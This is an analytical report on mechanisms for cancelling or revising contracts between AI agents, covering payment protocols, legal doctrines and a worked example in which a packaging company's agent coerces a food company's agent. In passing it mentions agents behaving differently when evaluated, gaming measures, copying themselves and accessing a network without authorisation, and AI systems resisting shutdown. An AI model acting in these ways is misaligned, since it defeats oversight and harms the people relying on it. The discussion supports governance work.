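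Shorter commitments are another possibility. In the games of *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, agents propose their next actions and are bound only if all accept. They decide again at the following step, so a mistaken commitment does not last long. But some agreements need longer commitments, such as when a caterer buys ingredients this week and gets paid next week.

### Cancellation at human speed

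Correction is more prominent in guidance for organisations that use AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, reviews the available safeguards. It suggests cancellation periods and named arbitrators for high-value commitments. It lists these alongside human approval and devices that make commitments binding, so it treats binding and correction as compatible. It also notes that cancellation periods and arbitrators work only at human speed.

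Suppose two agents have 24 hours to cancel a contract, and one of them makes a further deal every minute that relies on it. If a person spots a mistake after 20 hours, 1,200 other deals may depend on the first. B2C2's program had resold nearly a third of its bitcoin by the time Quoine reversed the trades. A cancellation period works better if both agents have to wait until the period ends before relying on the contract, but this limits cancellation periods to deals that can wait.

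An arbitrator also needs power over both sides. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation controls all the agents, platforms where several organisations accept common rules, and open networks with no central authority. A company can cancel a deal between its own agents, and a platform can make its members accept an arbitrator. On an open network, the winning side may have no one to enforce the arbitrator's decision.

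An AI arbitrator would decide faster but might miss the mistake. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined customer-service agents on a standard test and found premature commitments in 60 of 540 episodes. All but two were in the airline tasks, where the rate was 19%. AI judges at the level of GPT-4.1 approved between 9 and 11 of the 11 cases that people had confirmed as premature. The judge in the trading game was far more accurate, but it only had to decide whether an agreement covered a particular square. Newer models may well do better at spotting premature commitments.

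Agents also need to know whose cancellation counts. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), an agent promises one person in a group chat to do something, such as book a room, and then receives a cancellation. The sender varies across 1,440 episodes. In some, the person who received the promise had let a colleague decide. In others, a manager cancels a subordinate's request, and according to the paper this has no single right answer unless the organisation has a policy. A right to cancel can therefore create a new risk, because an agent that obeys the wrong person may drop a promise someone else is relying on.

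### How payment schemes handle a change of mind

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, sets rules for agents that shop on someone's behalf. A shopper might tell an agent to buy shoes once the price drops below $100. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the shopper signs an "open" mandate that contains these limits. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase, and the merchant checks it against the limits. A merchant who is unsure what the shopper wants can require the shopper to return and confirm.

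The main specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, sets out no procedure for revoking a mandate before it expires. It instead recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent enough time for the task. Revocation matters little when a mandate covers a single evening's shopping, but a mandate that waits for a price to drop may need to last for months. The *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, criticised the earlier version of AP2 because withdrawing an agent's authority meant updating every payment processor by hand. BIAN was promoting its own protocol as the solution.

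After the purchase, the shopper has to rely on older remedies such as the chargeback, in which a bank reverses a card payment that its customer disputes. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves dispute handling to others. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis, notes that AP2 does not define or change how card networks and banks process payments. PayPal says that responsibility lies with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not the agent.

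Better evidence can make a purchase either easier or harder to undo. If the agent pays $120 for the shoes, the mandate is proof that it exceeded the limit. If it pays $95 for the wrong size and the mandate does not mention size, the same record is evidence that the shopper authorised the purchase. A European consumer would presumably still have the right to withdraw within 14 days, but a business that bought through an agent would not have that right. Statutes on automated contracting may help with some errors.

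The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, also limits authority in advance. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes its payment tokens, which work only for a set amount, merchant and checkout session, and then expire. ACP includes a way to cancel a checkout, according to *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026). Refunds go through an ordinary payment processor.

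Agents that pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, may have no bank or card network to ask for a reversal. Some researchers therefore want to build a way to reverse the payment into the payment system. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that AP2 does not itself provide for escrow or reimbursement, and proposes a settlement system that would take over once AP2 has authorised a deal.

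*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) copies the way online shops handle orders. The seller holds the goods for a limited time, during which the buyer can cancel. After that, the order is firm and any refund follows the seller's own rules. A hotel could hold a room for ten minutes while an agent checked the dates with its user, and would lose very little if the user said no. If the seller spends nothing on the order until the hold ends, this is the same sequence that worked in the sale between the supplier and the buyer.

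## Which mechanisms could work between AI agents

Six legal and technical mechanisms might let AI agents undo or change their agreements.

| Mechanism | Who may use it | On what ground | Until when | At what price | Acts already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation before performance | Either party, or only the one the rule protects | None needed | A fixed deadline, before either side performs | Nothing, or a small fee | There are few or none |
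| Priced exit | Either party | None needed | The work is complete | A sum agreed in advance | They stand |
| Exit on notice | Either party | Usually none | Any time, but the exit takes effect only after the notice period | Performing during the notice period | They stand, and some duties may continue |
| Duress | The threatened party | An improper threat that left no reasonable alternative | A reasonable time after the threat ends | Proving the threat | Each side returns what it received |
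| Unconscionability | A court, when a party asks it to | Grossly unfair bargaining, terms or both | Usually when someone tries to enforce the agreement | Proving the unfairness | The court may cancel everything or only the unfair clause |
| Ban on terms that remove the power to revise | A principal or successor, who can ignore the banned term | The term itself | No deadline | Nothing for ignoring the term, though later changes may require compensation | The rest of the agreement stands |

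### A ten-year deal signed in eight seconds

Suppose a food company and a packaging company both use AI agents for their purchasing. The packaging company also runs the software that controls the food company's warehouse. The packaging company's agent threatens to cut off the software unless the food company buys all its cartons from the packaging company for ten years, at €1 million a year. Other suppliers charge €900,000, so the deal would cost the food company an extra €1 million in total. But the food company would need three weeks to move its warehouse to other software, and would lose €500,000 a week in the meantime. The food company's agent chooses the smaller loss, and the two agents sign within eight seconds.

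The packaging company's agent then orders an €800,000 machine that can make only these cartons. The food company's agent sends the packaging company two years of confidential sales forecasts. The next morning, a manager at the food company reads the contract.

### Seven requirements

A person or program has to establish grounds for undoing the deal. A program can easily check that a deadline has not passed or that a signed notice has arrived. The contracts that Ciliberto and colleagues designed depend on precise statements of this kind. "The threat was improper" is not precise enough, so duress and unconscionability need a fact-finder, such as a court or an arbitrator. Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have long inferred intent or attributed it to someone, and would attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people or companies. A court would therefore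 not have to decide whether software can intend to frighten anyone.

The time allowed for reconsidering has to suit whoever is checking the deal. An agent that runs the same model on the same facts will probably reach the same answer however long it waits. Waiting helps only if it allows something new, such as a check by a different model, a longer calculation or a review by a person. A person may need a day, which is a short delay for a ten-year contract but far too long for one that lasts ten minutes.

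Restitution is often impossible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They provisionally classified 536 tools that AI agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they thought only 31 allowed exact restoration, and put 115 in the class hardest to undo. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving ratings an AI system had suggested, and rated only two tools as allowing exact restoration. So people may disagree about what counts as reversible even before a dispute begins.

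The forecasts fail the third condition because the packaging company has seen them. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an operator can always roll back an agent's own context, the information it is working with. The packaging company could therefore make its agent forget the forecasts. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that cancelling an action does not remove copied data, and the food company could not check whether other copies remained. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 that offered any rollback. Fewer still could reverse an effect outside the system, such as a payment.

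Nobody can take back a secret, so it is safer to ask for approval before an agent sends it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs through a program that asks for approval when an agent has read data and is about to send something out. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and the program would have asked for approval in all 29. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or changes data, would have caught 18. Catching the other 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The replay could not show how people would have responded.

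Outsiders who relied on the agreement need protection too. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased changes someone else had made since. Merging the two versions preserved those changes if they were in a different paragraph, and otherwise left the conflict unresolved. Similarly, if cancelling the carton deal also cancelled the order for the machine, the machine's maker would bear a loss through no fault of its own. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that outsiders should be able to challenge an agent's action without access to the company's internal systems.

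A party also has to stay identifiable. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical homeowner who asks an AI agent to speed up their home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and calls in AI systems from other companies. Three months later, investigators ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, but some of the agents no longer exist. The carton deal is easier because two companies are responsible for it, so replacing an agent does not change who owes what.

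Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued, and it would act only through messages carrying its digital certificate. The certificate could presumably also prove that a cancellation came from the right party, whichever copy of the agent sent it.

None of this helps if the parties can bind themselves more firmly outside the system. The packaging company could demand a €2 million deposit in a smart contract that pays out if the food company ever buys cartons elsewhere. The food company might then be legally free to leave but lose more by leaving than by staying.

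Finally, agents should not be able to use exit to speculate for free or to threaten the other party. A purchasing agent with a free right to cancel could sign with 20 carton suppliers, wait until the deadline and keep only the cheapest. Each supplier would have reserved capacity for a customer with perhaps a one in twenty chance of staying. With a €500 cancellation fee, dropping the other 19 suppliers would cost €9,500. Exit can also be a threat, as when the packaging company threatened to stop supplying its software.

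The table compares the mechanisms with these requirements. Its entries and the six verdicts that follow are inferences, because nobody appears to have tested a right to undo contracts between AI agents.

| Requirement | Mechanisms that can meet it | Mechanisms that struggle |
|---|---|---|
| A fact-finder, or a trigger a program can check | Early cancellation, priced exit, notice | Duress and unconscionability, which need judgment, and the ban if a term hides its effect |
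| Enough time for whoever is checking | Early cancellation, priced exit, notice, the ban | Duress and unconscionability, because courts are slow |
| Restitution | Early cancellation and the ban, which usually leave little to return | The other four, if one side has shared a secret |
| Protection for outsiders who relied | Early cancellation, notice, the ban, and unconscionability if the court removes only one clause | Priced exit, because outsiders do not receive the fee, and duress |
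| An identifiable party | Early cancellation, because neither side owes much afterwards | The other five, unless a person or company stands behind the agent |
| No stronger binding device elsewhere | None | All six, though a court that finds duress might order the return of a deposit |
| No use as a bet or a threat | Duress and unconscionability, which require proof, and the ban | Early cancellation, notice, and priced exit if the fee is low |

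### Cancellation before performance

Early cancellation looks like the most promising of the six mechanisms. It needs only a clock and a signed notice, and there is little to return if both sides wait until the deadline passes before acting on the agreement. With a one-day window, the manager could have cancelled in the morning, the packaging company would have had a reason to delay ordering its machine, and the food company could have held back its forecasts.

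But the packaging company could then have cut off the software, which would have cost the food company €1.5 million. The food company would need more than three weeks to cancel, so that it could move its warehouse first. Early cancellation is therefore better at correcting a hasty decision than a forced one. A party that plans to use a threat will also refuse a long cancellation window, so a rule that the agents cannot waive would have to require one.

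The rule could also require the principal to confirm large contracts before they bind, since a company signs few of them. Agents might avoid this by splitting a large contract into small ones, so the size threshold would have to apply to the combined value of all the principal's deals with the same partner.

The waiting period proposed for commitment races is also a form of early cancellation, and it too would have to be a rule agents could not avoid.

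### Priced exit

Paying to leave suits agents that made a deal freely and whose losses are mostly financial. Suppose the food company could leave by paying the part of the machine's cost that the packaging company had not yet recovered. The fee would start at €800,000 and fall by €80,000 a year. Once the food company had moved its warehouse, it would pay about €800,000 to avoid about €1 million in extra costs. The packaging company would recover what it spent on the machine, so the food company could not force down the price by threatening to leave.

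This is still a poor remedy for the original threat, because the food company would lose €800,000 to get out of a contract it never wanted. The packaging company's agent could also have used its threat to demand an exit fee of €1.2 million, which would never have been worth paying. A platform could prevent this by limiting exit fees to documented costs, but someone would have to check the documents.

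An agent without assets would have to back the fee with a deposit, which would be a burden if it signed thousands of contracts.

### Exit on notice

Long contracts between agents should normally let either side leave on notice. The notice period should give the other party enough time to replace what it is losing. Faster agents may not shorten that period much, because if replacing a service means moving a warehouse, and the move takes three weeks, negotiating faster won't speed it up.

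A rule like this in the software contract could have prevented the threat. If the packaging company had owed 30 days' notice, the food company could have refused the carton deal and moved its warehouse before the software stopped. A long notice period can protect the party that does not want to leave.

In the carton contract, a year's notice would limit the food company's extra costs to a little over €100,000 if it left as soon as it could. But the packaging company would have recovered only about €80,000 of what it spent on the machine, so it would probably want an exit fee as well. Agents that make large investments for each other may need both a notice period and an exit fee.

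### Duress

The companies behind the agents should still be able to claim duress in court, but agents probably could not apply the rule to each other. A court's decision would depend partly on the software contract. If the packaging company had promised to provide the software for another year, an American court might well find its threat improper. If the company could stop providing the software on a day's notice, an English court would probably call this hard bargaining, as in the Times Travel case. An AI judge that read only the negotiation could not tell whether the threat was improper. It might also miss a threat that an agent had phrased as a warning about limited capacity.

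AI agents may make some of the evidence easier to obtain, because their negotiations can leave a complete record. A court might even be able to run Elhauge's test for telling a contrived threat from a genuine warning, by giving a copy of the packaging company's agent the same facts but no way to make demands. If the copy kept the software running, the threat was probably contrived. But the company might have updated the agent since, and the copy might realise it was being tested. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that AI agents often recognise when someone is evaluating them and then behave differently.

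If a program detects a possible threat, it could extend the cancellation window until a person has reviewed the deal. A false alarm would then cause only a delay, whereas automatic cancellation might end a good contract.

If a court set the carton deal aside, each company would return what it had received or pay for it. The maker of the machine should keep its money because it knew nothing of the threat. The packaging company, which made the threat, would be left with a machine it could not use. It would also still know the forecasts, since no court order could remove that knowledge.

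### Unconscionability

Unconscionability would probably be the least useful of the six mechanisms between companies' agents. The carton price is about 11% above market, which is high but not grossly unfair. Courts would also have less sympathy for a company that chose to use a purchasing agent than for a driver who had to accept Uber's standard terms.

The argument for relief is stronger when one agent is much less capable than the other. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) notes that most American states let children set aside their contracts because children might agree to foolish bargains. Today's AI systems sometimes agree to them too, and the paper cites a report of a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. Treating an AI agent's contracts like a child's would protect its principal, but it would also let the principal keep the good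 deals and cancel the bad ones. Other companies might then refuse to deal with the agent, and the principal would have less reason to use a better agent.

A platform could replace the doctrine with a price limit that a program can check, like the one that might have prevented the Quoine dispute. But a limit of twice the market price would not block the carton deal, and would still let an agent overcharge by 90%.

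### A ban on giving up the power to revise

Suppose the carton contract also said that the food company could not replace its purchasing agent for ten years, and that no later version of the agent could reopen the contract. A ban on such clauses seems worth adopting because it preserves the other ways out. The rest of the contract would stand, so the food company would still have to buy the cartons, but it could replace the agent and use any exit the contract or the law gave it.

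The ban would reduce credibility only slightly if it protected the power to revise without excusing anyone from paying damages. A company could shut down its agent at any time but would remain liable for what the agent had promised, much as the American government could change its banking rules but owed damages to the savings banks.

The ban would also matter in a dispute about AI rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) describes experts' worry that such rights would outlaw the switch people need to shut down a dangerous system. It argues that the law can balance AI rights against this need, as it does when human rights conflict. Under the ban, an agent could not use a contract to take away its principal's switch.

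A contract can have the same effect indirectly, for instance by making the food company forfeit a large deposit if it replaces its agent. Courts would therefore have to consider a term's effect as well as its wording. The ban would be hardest to enforce in a commitment race, where an agent may bind itself or its successor by rewriting code, leaving no contract for a court to void. The ban would then have to apply to the developers and companies that give agents this ability, and inspectors would need access to the code. An agent that obeyed the ban might also lose out to one that did not.

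### The argument for binding promises

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that enforceable contracts could prevent a catastrophic conflict between people and advanced AI systems. Current law treats an AI system as property, so its owner can shut it down or change its goals. A capable system whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down.

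In the model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A peace agreement would not help, because a side that broke it and won could leave nobody to bring a lawsuit and no court to enforce the agreement.

Small trades are different because courts can enforce them. Without a contract, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the seller gets nothing. Both sides expect to be cheated, so they do not trade, and each gets 1. If a court makes the cheater pay, cheating brings only 2, while an honest trade brings each side 3. After 1,667 honest trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

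Salib and Goldstein say that giving less weight to future gains would generally just require more trades. This holds only if the reduction is small. If the value of each trade drops by more than 0.06% from the one before, the total never reaches 5,000. Agents that trade thousands of times a day could meet this condition, but people who trade with them occasionally might not. Peace is also not guaranteed in the model, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

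Their argument is mostly about deals between people and AI systems, but it also applies to AI agents with conflicting interests. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt co-wrote, accepts that rights to contract and own property could make promises between people and AI systems more credible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also proposes extending contract and agency law to AI agents, so that people need not depend on an agent's goodwill.

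How much a right to cancel would weaken this argument depends on when the parties could use it. If a buyer could take the goods, cancel and pay nothing, cheating would again bring 5 and trade would stop. If the parties could cancel only before either performed, each would get 1 from a cancelled trade, as if they had never agreed. Cancelling one trade in ten would lower the average gain from 3 to 2.8, and cooperation would become more profitable than an attack after 1,786 trades instead of 1,667. The loss would be smaller if many of the cancelled trades were mistakes.

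Exit rights may also favour the faster or stronger party. A fast agent can watch prices until just before the deadline and then cancel, leaving a slower one no time to find another partner. A right for both parties to leave on a day's notice also mainly helps the packaging company if it can find another customer in a day but the food company needs three weeks to replace its software. Requiring longer notice from the party that is harder to replace would reduce this advantage.

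Salib and Goldstein see a similar danger if people remain free to destroy AI systems, because people's offers to those systems would resemble threats. If a ban still let principals shut down their agents, an agent bargaining with its own principal would still face this problem. The problem matters less when two agents bargain for different companies, since neither company can shut down the other's agent.

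### Who would enforce these rules

Kolt expects AI agents to become "consumers of law", meaning they will use contracts and courts to carry out their tasks. An agent that paid for data and never received it might want to sue for a refund, but it could not currently sue in its own name because AI agents are not legal persons. Kolt mentions that it might hire people to help. The food company can sue, so it can invoke duress and unconscionability. These doctrines would be of little use to an agent with no person or company behind it.

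Making agents legal persons might not solve this. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through people who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. The A-corp would at least have human owners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) reports that Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 based on a similar idea, which would create companies run entirely by AI agents.

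Kolt doubts that punishing the agents themselves would work well. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, and people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. Nobody knows whether punishment would deter such agents, because their motives may differ from those of people and companies. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that every agent needs computing power, so one that could lose its resources has a reason to obey the law. This argument is more convincing for an agent with long-term plans than for one whose task ends in an hour.

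Agents might instead follow the law because they accept it as a duty, an idea Kolt takes from H.L.A. Hart. Such an agent would respect a valid cancellation even if nobody could punish it for refusing. Kolt considers it an open question whether researchers can build such an agent, since AI agents tend to find ways to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage.

AI judges could decide disputes quickly, but Kolt warns that many legal AI systems may rely on the same few models and share their biases. If an arbitrator used the same model as the packaging company's agent, it might wrongly find that agent's terms reasonable because both have the same biases. He also fears that agents could write rules in their own favour, which might include the rules on when they can cancel.

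Enforcement can also be too effective. Kolt worries that AI systems could punish every breach so quickly that people would have no chance to challenge an unjust rule. Similarly, a smart contract that paid out the food company's deposit within a second would do so before the manager knew there was a dispute. Delaying the payment would leave time to claim duress.

On the open networks that Reid and colleagues describe, where nobody can enforce common rules, agents would be safer making small, short deals. A food company that bought its cartons a week at a time would risk only about €19,000 if the seller took its money and disappeared. But no supplier would buy an €800,000 machine for a customer that could leave the following week.
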